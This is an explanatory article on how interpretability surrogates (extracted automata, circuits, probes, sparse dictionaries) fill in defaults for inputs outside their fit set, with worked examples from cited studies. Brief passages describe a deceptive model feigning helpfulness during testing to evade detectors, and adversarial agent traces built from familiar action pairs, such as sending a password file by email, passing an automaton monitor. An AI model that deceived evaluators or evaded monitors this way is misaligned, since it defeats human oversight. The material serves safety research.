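# What interpretability surrogates assume about inputs they never saw

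## What is an interpretability surrogate, and what is a default?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts text well, and nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the result an interpretability gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Researchers often try to narrow the gap by building something simpler than the network, studying it, and applying the conclusions to the network. This simpler object is a surrogate, which stands in for all or part of a model in explaining or predicting what the model does.

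Some anatomy first. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of units called neurons, reworks each position separately. Both add to what earlier layers produced. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the state at a position after the last layer, L, as a running sum:

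h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and a(k) and m(k) are what attention and the MLP add at layer k. Heads, MLPs, neurons and whole layers are the network's components. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations depend on the input, so studying them requires first choosing some inputs.

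### Four surrogates

The extracted automaton is the oldest of the four; Barez and colleagues trace it to work of the early 1990s. It is a machine with finitely many states and a transition for each pair of state and symbol. Researchers build it from a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory vector as it reads. They group the recorded memory vectors into states and note which state followed each recorded pair of state and symbol. Given a string, the automaton outputs a verdict such as "accept" or "reject", and people use it to work out the rule the network has learned. If a pair of state and symbol never came up in the recordings, its transition is missing.

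A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour. In a well-known example, the behaviour is naming which of two people in a sentence receives something. To find a circuit, researchers ablate components and check whether the behaviour changes. Ablating a component means replacing its output with a substitute value, such as zero, its mean, or its value on another input. The circuit's output is the model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. People use circuits to explain how a model does a task and to decide where to intervene.

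Companies already run probes on live traffic. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that detects a property from a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained theirs at Google DeepMind on prompts labeled by whether they sought help with a cyberattack. The simplest version multiplies each token's activation by a learned direction, averages the results over the prompt, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. A score above a chosen threshold can trigger a safeguard. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Probes are often graded by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

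A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of study, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A sparse dictionary addresses this by approximating each activation as the sum of a few directions from a learned list. Researchers usually train the dictionary as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on unlabeled activations. Each entry, or latent, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input. The output is an approximate copy of the activation and a short list of active latents, which people name and then use to describe what the model is representing.

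### Fit set, coverage and fidelity

Researchers build all four surrogates from a finite sample of inputs, or of the activations those inputs produce, called the fit set. A surrogate's coverage is the inputs, features and combinations of features for which the fit set determines its output. Outside its coverage, the surrogate applies a default, which is a value or rule that comes from the method. An automaton needs some entry for a missing transition, a circuit needs substitutes for the parts it leaves out, a probe extends its straight boundary, and a sparse dictionary approximates activations with the directions it has.

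Coverage has an older and slightly different meaning. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a region that the researcher chooses by drawing a sphere around one input, then fits a simple model inside that sphere. In one of the paper's toy examples, widening the sphere flips the sign of a feature's coefficient, so the same feature counts for a prediction at one radius and against it at another. With a language model, whoever collects the prompts determines the coverage, often without meaning to.

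The number of prompts doesn't settle it either. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of synthetic conversation and scored them on other kinds. On the unfamiliar kinds, probes for high-stakes situations reached an AUROC of 0.98, while probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction reached 0.80. One kind of conversation covers most of the concept of high stakes but much less of the concept of instruction-following.

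Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate agrees with the model, even where the model is wrong. Circuit papers call their normalised version faithfulness. Probes fit this definition a little awkwardly because their labels come from people or from another model, so agreement with the label has to stand in for agreement with the network. A fidelity score describes a surrogate on a particular set of inputs. When later inputs differ from those in the fit set, which is called distribution shift, the score may no longer apply.

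In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. They then simplified one attention head by reducing its key and query vectors to as few as four dimensions. On strings whose bracket pattern had occurred in training, the simplified and original models made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original still closed its brackets almost perfectly but the simplified version deviated considerably, so anyone relying on the surrogate would have underrated the model. Another simplification, which forced the head to attend to a single position, slightly outperformed the original on deeper nesting and would have led them to overrate it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post" (2026)*, a position paper, uses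 the phrase "illusion of understanding" for explanations that researchers validate only on the distribution that produced them.

### What a fidelity score leaves out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides notation for the general problem that the bracket experiment illustrates. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper points out that interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. As the first step of its proposed remedy, it treats every explanation as a surrogate fitted to a task, and defines a task as a triple (μ, E, D).

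The distribution μ runs over queries: it fixes which questions about the network the explanation should answer and how much each one counts. A query may concern ordinary behaviour (what does the network output on this prompt?) or an intervention (what would it output if someone forced this activation to zero?). E is the class of allowed explanations, for instance all linear probes or all circuits. D measures the error between the network's answer and the surrogate's. For a finite list of queries, the overall error of an explanation e is a weighted sum:

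L(e) = Σ μ(q) × D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness are special cases. For probe accuracy, the queries are observations without intervention, E contains linear maps, and D is a classification loss. For circuit faithfulness, E contains subgraphs of the network, the queries are about the output after ablating everything outside the subgraph, and D is a divergence between two output distributions.

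A query with μ(q) = 0 adds nothing to L(e), however large the surrogate's error on it. A low L(e) is therefore no evidence about such queries unless some further assumption connects them to queries with positive weight. Testing fewer queries doesn't help either, because when at least one allowed explanation is perfect, removing queries from μ can only enlarge the set of perfect explanations or leave it unchanged. In practice, researchers estimate L from a sample, so a query with a tiny positive weight will usually go untested too.

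### A table with one row missing

A lookup table is the smallest example of the problem. Suppose someone wants to predict whether a chat model will refuse a request, using two features: whether the request concerns a dangerous chemical and whether it is written as fiction. There are four possible inputs, each with a yes/no answer, and the fit set contains three of them.

| Dangerous chemical? | Fiction? | Does the model refuse? |
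|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no record |

One rule that fits is "the model refuses whenever the request concerns a dangerous chemical", which puts "yes" in the last row. Another is "the model refuses such requests unless they are fiction", which puts "no" there. Both score 100% on the recorded rows but disagree on the last row, the only one left to predict. In the notation above, μ gives each recorded row a weight of one third and the last row a weight of zero.

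The gap widens quickly with the number of features. Ten yes/no features make a table of 1,024 rows. If 1,000 of them are recorded, the 24 blanks can be filled in 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million, and every completed table has perfect fidelity to the recorded rows. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes a milder form of this, known to statisticians as the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform almost identically while relying on different features.

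There is some reason to prefer the simpler rule. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) reports an experiment with small networks that had to copy a point in three-dimensional space. Some learned to copy everywhere, and the experimenters trained others to copy on the source data but give wrong outputs on the target data. All of them fitted the source data, and the network that copied everywhere had markedly smaller weights, so a preference for simplicity would have picked the right one. But the experiment also shows that a network can fit the source data with a scrambled rule, and a chat model may well have learned the fiction exception. Preferring the shorter rule is therefore an assumption about the model, which may be a good one but can't be confirmed from the three recorded rows.

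A default is silent when the answer it fills in looks like any other. A careful clerk would leave the last row blank, but either rule fills it in like the rest. Similarly, a probe's formula turns any activation into a number between 0 and 1. Machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" on unexpected inputs (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, *Failing Loudly*, 2018). A silent default can be correct, but a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it comes from a record or from the default.

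### Three ways of being unseen

So far, "unseen" has covered several situations that need different checks. The simplest is a new input, which differs from everything in the fit set in some way a researcher could measure. For example, a very long prompt is new to a probe trained on short ones. Kramár and colleagues deliberately left long prompts out of their training data because including them raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results.

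A new combination of features is harder to notice because each feature is familiar. The missing row of the table combines a dangerous chemical with a fictional form, and the fit set includes both, but never together. Checking features one at a time will not find such gaps. With ten yes/no features, two inputs (one with every answer "yes", one with every answer "no") show both values of every feature but leave 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations unseen.

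A surrogate can also lack a feature or component altogether, as when a dictionary has no latent for a concept or a circuit excludes a head. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a toy network that isolates this case. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit that keeps A and ablates B to zero gives the right output for both values of X, so its fidelity is perfect on every possible input. But if we force B to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0.

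More inputs could not have exposed that error, because the fit set already contained both possible inputs. Intervening on the excluded node does expose it. Once μ includes interventions on A and on B, the circuit that keeps both nodes becomes the only perfect explanation. In the toy example, B never differs from A without an intervention. In a large network, an unusual prompt or further training might activate one pathway without the other, and a circuit that had passed every ordinary test would then be wrong.

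### Why safety cases tend to fall outside coverage

Much of the interest in surrogates comes from people who want to use them on inputs for which they have no records. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", and they list behaviour in unseen situations among the things interpretability should help predict. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its interpretability techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. The inputs that matter most for these purposes are unusually likely to be missing from a fit set.

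One reason is that some failures are too rare to show up reliably in evaluations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a failure occurs on one query in a million, a random sample of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of containing it, but a billion queries would contain about a thousand instances. Labelled conversations are also scarce for the concepts developers most want to monitor, Checkervarty observes, so developers usually ask another language model to write the training data.

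Novelty is another, since users and attackers keep producing prompts that did not exist when researchers built the surrogate. The hardest case is concealment. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. The available examples are ambiguous, because a model that misbehaves on a trigger phrase may only be executing a conditioned reflex, and a model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A model capable of strategic deception could also feign helpfulness during testing, which would keep its deceptive behaviour out of the recordings researchers use to build a detector. A probe fitted to role-play and trigger phrases will still return a score for such a model,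 but that score is a default unless strategic deception happens to look the same inside the network as the behaviour the probe was fitted to.

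## What does an extracted automaton do at a transition it never recorded?

The transitions of an extracted automaton can be written out as a table. Some entries come from recordings of the network, and the rest come from a rule the researcher chose, so this surrogate's default is explicit. Researchers can also change the rule without changing the recorded entries and measure the effect.

### From recordings to a table

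When researchers treat clusters of memory vectors as states, the same state and symbol sometimes lead to different next states in the recordings. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes the common remedy of keeping only the most frequent transition.

Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, kept all of them and attached probabilities. They worked with two recurrent networks that read ordinary English. One sorted news titles into seven topics, and the other labelled Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. The extraction goes like this:

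1. Run the network on the training sentences and record its output after every word. For the toxicity network, that is a running estimate of how likely the comment is to be toxic.
2. Group the outputs with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points into the same cluster. Each cluster becomes a state. The news automaton had 40 clusters and the toxicity automaton 20.
3. For each word w, count how often the network went from state i to state j on reading it. Call this count T(i, j).
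4. Turn the counts into probabilities by dividing each one by the total of its row:

E(i, j) = T(i, j) / [T(i, 1) + T(i, 2) + … + T(i, n)]

To classify a sentence, the automaton starts with all its weight on an initial state and redistributes the weight at each word using that word's table. At the end, it averages the states' typical outputs, weighting each output by its state's final weight.

The division in step 4 fails when a row adds up to zero, which happens whenever the word never came up while the network was in state i. This is uncommon with a two-letter alphabet, but English has many rare words. Wei and colleagues use Zipf's law to estimate how rare they are. Under this law, the r-th most frequent word in a text occurs in proportion to 1/r. If a dataset has N words, m of them distinct, the r-th word occurs about N / (r × ln m) times, so the word in the middle of the ranking occurs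 about 2N / (m × ln m) times. The news dataset has 205,927 words, 20,317 of them distinct, so its middle-ranked word occurs about twice.

Half the words in the dataset occur about twice or less. A word that occurs twice can fill at most two of the 40 rows in its table, so the researcher must fill the remaining 38 or more by rule.

### Filling the empty row

Wei and colleagues illustrate the choice with a single word and three states. These are the counts:

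| State before the word | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows become (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The bottom row has nothing to divide.

The simplest option is to fill the missing row with zeros. Any weight on state 3 then disappears when the automaton reads the word. After a few uncommon words, a sentence may have no weight left, and every label then scores zero. Uniform filling puts 1/3 in each entry instead, which keeps the weight but spreads it evenly over the states, whatever the word was.

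The rule that Wei and colleagues propose borrows from similar states. It assumes that states with similar average outputs react to a word in similar ways, and also that some words leave the network where it was. In the example, state 1 is closer to state 3 than state 2 is, and its counts get twice the weight. The weighted counts are 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 for a move to state 1, 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 for a move to state 2, and 0 for staying in state 3. Dividing by their total gives (0.3, 0.7, 0). The rule then mixes this borrowed row with a row that stays put, here in equal parts:

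0.5 × (0.3, 0.7, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.15, 0.35, 0.5)

Wei and colleagues built one automaton with each rule and counted how often its label agreed with the network's on test sentences.

| Filling rule | Row for state 3 in the example | Agreement on news | Agreement on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (0, 0, 0) | 26% | 57% |
| Uniform | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 60% | 86% |
| Similar states | (0.15, 0.35, 0.5) | 80% | 91% |

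With the same networks, recordings and clusters, changing only the filling rule made a difference of 54 percentage points on news. The spread was smaller on toxic comments, but half of that dataset was toxic, so 57% is close to what guessing would achieve.

Much of the similar-state rule's gain may come from assuming that an unrecorded word changes nothing. In these experiments, the rule gave a weight of 0.7 to staying in the current state and only 0.3 to the borrowed row. When Wei and colleagues added a fixed chance of staying put to every row of the uniform automaton, its agreement on news rose from 60% to 71% without any borrowing. The assumption seems reasonable for sorting news titles, where many rare words are probably names. It seems worse for a toxicity classifier, because a rare slur may be the one word that matters, and the rule keeps at least 70% of the weight in place in any state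 where the recordings lack that word.

The agreement rates also cover whole test sets, which mix sentences whose transitions were all recorded with sentences that passed through filled rows. We therefore can't tell from the 80% how often the filled rows were right.

Recording more of the network's behaviour reduces the dependence on the rule. Wei and colleagues made new sentences by replacing some words with synonyms and others with an "unknown word" placeholder, and ran the network on those too. With this larger fit set and the extra chance of staying put, the similar-state automaton reached 84% on news and 94% on toxic comments. Its lead over uniform filling on news shrank from 11 points to 8. The placeholder also covers a case that the similar-state rule can't handle. If a word never occurred in any state, every row of its table is empty, so there is nothing to borrow and the rule divides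 by zero.

### Rejecting and merging

Automata that only accept or reject strings often reject by default. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) sends every undefined transition to an error state that the automaton can never leave. For example, an automaton for the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on has no transition for the second b in abb, so it rejects that string. The rejection is correct, but the automaton would also reject a valid string if it lacked a transition only because there were too few recordings.

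Merrill and Tsilivis start from a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every beginning of every recorded string. The tree reproduces the recordings perfectly but never accepts a valid string that it doesn't contain. They then merge states if both accept or both reject and their memory vectors point in nearly the same direction. The merged state keeps the transitions of both, so each fills in transitions the other lacked, and only this merging lets the automaton accept new strings. The idea is the same as borrowing from similar states, except that a state gets all of another state's transitions or none.

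The researcher also chooses how similar two states must be to be merged. For the language in the example, a loose threshold merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string, while a strict one gave a correct automaton with more states than it needed. With the strict threshold and 300 recorded strings, the method matched the networks perfectly on six of seven standard test languages and averaged 99.6% on the seventh. The recorded strings had ten letters and the test strings had up to 50, so the merged automata also worked on longer inputs. But these languages have two letters and need only a handful of states, so the recordings could cover nearly every pair of state and letter. That is hardly possible with a vocabulary of 20,317 words.

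### Asking the network

When the network is available, a researcher can run it on the missing case. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) does this with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. For each state and each letter, L* takes a string that reaches the state, adds the letter, and runs the network on the result, both alone and with various endings attached. It therefore records a transition for every pair of state and letter. Once the answers form a complete and consistent table, L* outputs the smallest automaton that fits them.

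This candidate may still be wrong on strings that L* did not try. Testing them all is impossible, and Marzouk shows that, for a general class of recurrent language models, no algorithm can always decide whether the network and a weighted automaton are equivalent. Weiss and colleagues therefore approximate the check. They build a second, rough automaton by dividing the space of memory vectors into regions, starting with just one. They explore this automaton alongside the candidate, and when the two conflict, they run the network on the strings involved. If the candidate was wrong, they have a counterexample, which L* uses to improve it. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and start again.

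The search found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. An automaton extracted by clustering rejected every string, so it would not have helped either.

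A second example used balanced brackets mixed with letters. The search repeatedly found more deeply nested strings that the candidate automaton misclassified, and each counterexample added one level of nesting to the automaton. The automaton reached depth eight this way, while random sampling got no further than depth two. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

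The search for counterexamples stops when the candidate and the rough automaton agree, or when it reaches a limit on time or size. Their agreement does not guarantee that either matches the network. Of 54 trials on small random languages, 36 ended with exactly the language that the network was supposed to learn, but one stopped far too early, at a two-state automaton that fitted the network poorly. Extraction from the email network reached the time limit. The last candidate had 134 states, and its classifications of the training strings were nearly random, so the method showed that the network was wrong but did not explain what it did.

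Query learning still has a less visible default. L* tests each state with particular strings and a finite list of endings, and the automaton treats every other string that reaches the state like the ones tested. Querying also takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. An automaton with 40 states over the 20,317 words of the news dataset has 812,680 state-word pairs, each of which needs at least one run of the network. That is why researchers who study natural language have mostly kept counting recorded transitions and filling in the missing ones.

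### Automata of AI agents

Language models now often work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools over many steps and leave a log, or trace, of their actions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) extracts automata from twelve public collections of traces in areas such as coding, web browsing and customer service. Here the surrogate stands in for the whole agent (the model, its tools and its instructions), and the fit set consists of actions rather than activations.

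The method first translates each message into one of 6 to 42 action types, depending on the collection, such as "search", "edit" or "submit". It then builds a prefix tree from the resulting sequences and merges all states that share the same last action. This leaves one state per action type plus a starting state, so between 7 and 43 states. Finally, it drops any transition that occurred exactly once, unless that was the only way out of its state.

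Merging by last action is a strong assumption because it treats the agent's earlier actions as irrelevant to its next one. In traces from SWE-agent, a coding agent, Cho and colleagues report that the uncertainty about the next action is 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 bits given the last action, and 0.80 bits given the last two. The last action therefore provides most of the information that the last two provide together, but the automaton loses some by ignoring the earlier one.

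For predicting the next action, the default is add-one smoothing. If action a followed state q on C(q, a) occasions, out of C(q) in total, and there are |A| action types, then:

P(a | q) = [C(q, a) + 1] / [C(q) + |A|]

Suppose there are 24 action types and the recordings contain 100 steps out of some state. An action that never followed that state gets a probability of 1/124, or about 0.8%, and so does every other action that never followed it. Some of these zeros reflect a real constraint. In the airline customer-service traces, for instance, the agent can't call a tool right after writing to the user, because the user has to reply first. Others may reflect a shortage of traces. Smoothing gives an impossible action, a harmless rare one and a dangerous one the same 0.8%. (A monitor can also treat such an improbable step as a warning, which is a matter for a later section.)

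### How many traces are enough?

Cho and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of traces needed to record every transition. Suppose there are r transitions, and each appears in a randomly chosen trace with probability at least p_min. The chance that N independent traces all lack a particular transition is at most (1 − p_min)^N, which is no more than e^(−N × p_min). Adding this up over r transitions, the chance that at least one is missing is at most r × e^(−N × p_min). To keep that below some small number δ, it is enough to have:

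N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p_min

For the SWE-agent traces, Cho and colleagues used 51 transitions, a p_min of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05. The natural logarithm of 51/0.05, or 1,020, is about 6.93, and dividing that by 0.01 gives about 693 traces. Their training set had 1,600, more than twice as many.

The bound is correct, but it covers only transitions at least as common as p_min. A transition that occurs in one of every 10,000 traces has a 93% chance of being absent from 693 traces, and lowering p_min to 0.0001 to cover it would require about 69,300 traces. We also can't determine p_min from the data, because the transitions that would lower it are unrecorded.

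The bound requires only one occurrence of each transition, but the last step of the construction usually discards transitions that occurred only once. Under the same assumptions, guaranteeing that each of the 51 transitions appears in at least two traces takes roughly 920 traces instead of 693. The training set is large enough for that too, so the mismatch probably does little harm here.

The derivation requires independent traces from one fixed source. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between traces raises the requirement by about 11% on average, which is easy to allow for. Distribution shift is more serious because no similar correction exists for it. When the agent encounters a new tool, a new kind of task or a user who is trying to misuse it, the old traces come from a different source, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

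The paper's replay fitness score is the share of a trace's steps for which the automaton has a transition. On held-out traces, it was at least 0.997 in every collection. On the collections that Cho and colleagues checked, the automata also rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces, so they did not score well by allowing everything. But the held-out traces were a random fifth of the same collection, with the same tools, kinds of task and models as the rest, so a high score shows how well the automaton covers that collection.

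Two further comparisons are closer to a real shift. When Cho and colleagues replayed traces from one collection through an automaton built from another, fitness fell to between 0.00 and 0.51. Part of this drop occurs because an automaton has no transition for an action name that was absent from its traces. Fitness fell much less when the model changed but the tools and tasks stayed the same. In three customer-service collections, automata built from one model's traces replayed other models' traces with an average fitness of 0.96 to 0.99. This suggests that the tools and the task determine most of the transitions. However, all four models date from the first half of 2025, and it is uncertain whether today's more capable agents would follow the same paths.

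Even a perfect replay score is weak evidence of safe behaviour, because replay checks only adjacent pairs of actions. An agent might open a file of passwords, write an email and send it. If the fit set contains opening a file followed by writing an email, and writing an email followed by sending it, the whole trace replays perfectly, even if the three steps never occurred in a row. The automaton also doesn't distinguish one file from another. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial trace made of familiar pairs can pass. In their own data, replay fitness was no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of about 0.50. A classifier that also used the transition probabilities and details of each state, such as error rates and message lengths, reached up to 0.94, again on held-out traces from the same collections.

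### Testing against known states

In the studies of English text and agent logs, nobody knows what states the network or agent really has, if it has any. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences from a machine with known states. The machine moves among four hidden states with fixed probabilities, and each state emits one of six symbols. In the easy condition, the symbol usually reveals the state. In the hard condition, the four states emit nearly the same mix of symbols. The transition probabilities are identical in every condition.

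X then clustered the transformer's activations into four groups, matched the groups to the true states, and counted transitions on fresh sequences, with a little smoothing. The results below are KL divergences, which measure how far the estimated transition probabilities are from the true ones. Zero is a perfect match.

| How easy the states are to observe | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Random state labels |
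|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the hard condition, the extracted table was no better than one built from random labels, even though all 15 transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as is mathematically possible. A model can evidently do its task very well without its activations forming clusters that correspond to the states of the machine that produced its data.

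In the easy condition, the untrained transformers did about as well as the trained ones, presumably because the symbols reveal the state and even a random network passes that information along. A nearly correct table in that condition is therefore no evidence that the model learned anything resembling states. Training clearly helped only in the medium condition.

X also replaced activations in the models with activations from other sequences. If the clusters are real states, a replacement from the same cluster should change the output less than one from a different cluster. The difference between these two changes was 0.227 in the easy condition, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one, so the clusters lost nearly all their influence on the output as the extracted table lost its accuracy.

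These conditions favoured extraction because the method received the correct number of states and used the true labels to match clusters to them. X does not claim that large language models work as state machines. A researcher who tried the method on such a model would have neither the labels nor the correct number of states, but the clustering would still return a complete table.

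## What does a circuit put in place of the parts it leaves out?

A circuit uses its default on every input, whereas an extracted automaton uses its default only when it reaches a missing transition. Researchers can't delete the rest of the network, because later layers need some value from every component. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that nothing in a transformer's architecture marks one value as neutral. The researcher must therefore choose one, and the circuit's output depends on that choice.

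Much of the evidence comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", a model should continue with "Anna". The best-known IOI circuit consists of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The correct name's lead is its logit minus the other name's, so the lead is positive when the model scores the correct name higher.

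### Four substitutes

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output | What still reaches the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | nothing from that component |
| Mean | its average over a set of reference prompts | whatever the reference prompts have in common |
| Resample | its output on one other prompt | the same, plus details of the other prompt |
| Optimal | a constant trained to keep errors on the task low | whatever constant suits the task best |

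For IOI, the reference prompts usually have the same sentence structure but three different names, so no name is repeated and there is no correct answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a version that starts the constant at the component's mean and then trains it to reduce the model's loss on the task.

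Each method of replacing the omitted components makes an assumption about what they do. Zero ablation treats an output of zero as neutral, although a component may write nearly the same vector on every prompt and later layers may depend on it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation remove the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant. For example, every IOI reference prompt calls for a name, so the averages still carry the information that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model selects between names.

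They show the same thing in a tiny transformer built by hand to compute the proportion of x's among the letters so far. One connection in it matters only because it carries information about each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, so the correct circuit doesn't need the connection, but it does need it under zero ablation, which destroys the information. The correct circuit therefore depends on the researcher's choice of substitute, even with the same network and prompts.

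A mean-ablated circuit replaces the output of each omitted component with its average over a set of reference prompts, and it uses the same averages on every new input. That works only if the omitted components would have produced roughly those averages on the new input.

### The faithfulness score

Circuit papers usually report fidelity as a normalised score:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

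Here m is a measure of performance, such as the correct name's lead, averaged over the test prompts. G is the model with nothing ablated, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit's average lead equals the model's, and 0 means it equals the empty circuit's. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit's average lead is larger than the model's.

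The substitute affects m(C) and m(∅) but not m(G), so the score can change while the circuit and the prompts stay the same. The score is also a ratio of averages, so prompts where the circuit overshoots can cancel prompts where it undershoots. When Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit one prompt at a time, with a simpler formula that omits m(∅), a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own lead on them was close to zero.

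An invented example shows what the score can miss. Suppose that contributions to the lead simply add up. On the test prompts, the circuit contributes 2.0 and one omitted component contributes 0.4 on average. On the reference prompts, which have no right answer, the circuit's contribution averages zero and the omitted component's is again 0.4. With mean ablation:

- m(G) = 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4
- m(C) = 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4
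- m(∅) = 0 + 0.4 = 0.4
- faithfulness = (2.4 − 0.4) / (2.4 − 0.4) = 1

On a new prompt, the circuit might still contribute 2.0 while the omitted component writes −3.0. The model's lead would then be −1.0, so it would pick the wrong name. The mean-ablated circuit would still have the constant 0.4 in place of the −3.0, so it would predict a lead of 2.4. Zero ablation would give 2.0. Resampling could give the right answer only if one of the reference prompts produced a similar value. The circuit's perfect faithfulness score did not reveal this problem, because the omitted component had never done anything unusual on the test prompts.

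### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

The IOI circuit has the same problem. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts, and it chose the wrong name on 884 of them. They then used mean ablation to test four circuits, one found by hand and three found by algorithms. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors, so a reader relying on them would expect GPT-2 to succeed on most of the prompts where it fails. Guessing between the two names would have matched about half of the errors.

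The substitute matters here too. These are the results for the circuit found by hand:

| Substitute | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |

Optimal ablation reproduced the fewest of the model's errors, which makes sense because Zhang and colleagues trained its constants to match the model's output on prompts that the model nearly always answered correctly. Resampling reproduced the most errors but had the lowest faithfulness. Some of its success may be noise, because a circuit that makes more mistakes of every kind will match more of the model's mistakes by chance.

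Errors also tend to occur where the model's lead is small, so a slight disturbance can flip the answer. This explains only part of the gap, because the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers where the lead was equally small.

Putting omitted heads back gives better evidence. A search selected 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence to add to the circuit. On 26,000 fresh prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind never raised the share of reproduced errors above 41.3%.

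Many of the recovered errors depended on the object being given. In sentences such as "gave a bone to", heads outside the original circuit passed on information about the bone, which disturbed the heads that normally stop the model from repeating a name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the word "snack" would have produced, the extended circuit gave the correct name again on 107 of 137 recovered errors. Averaging over the reference prompts had erased the influence of any particular object, which rarely matters but determined the answer on these prompts.

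### One circuit, several verdicts

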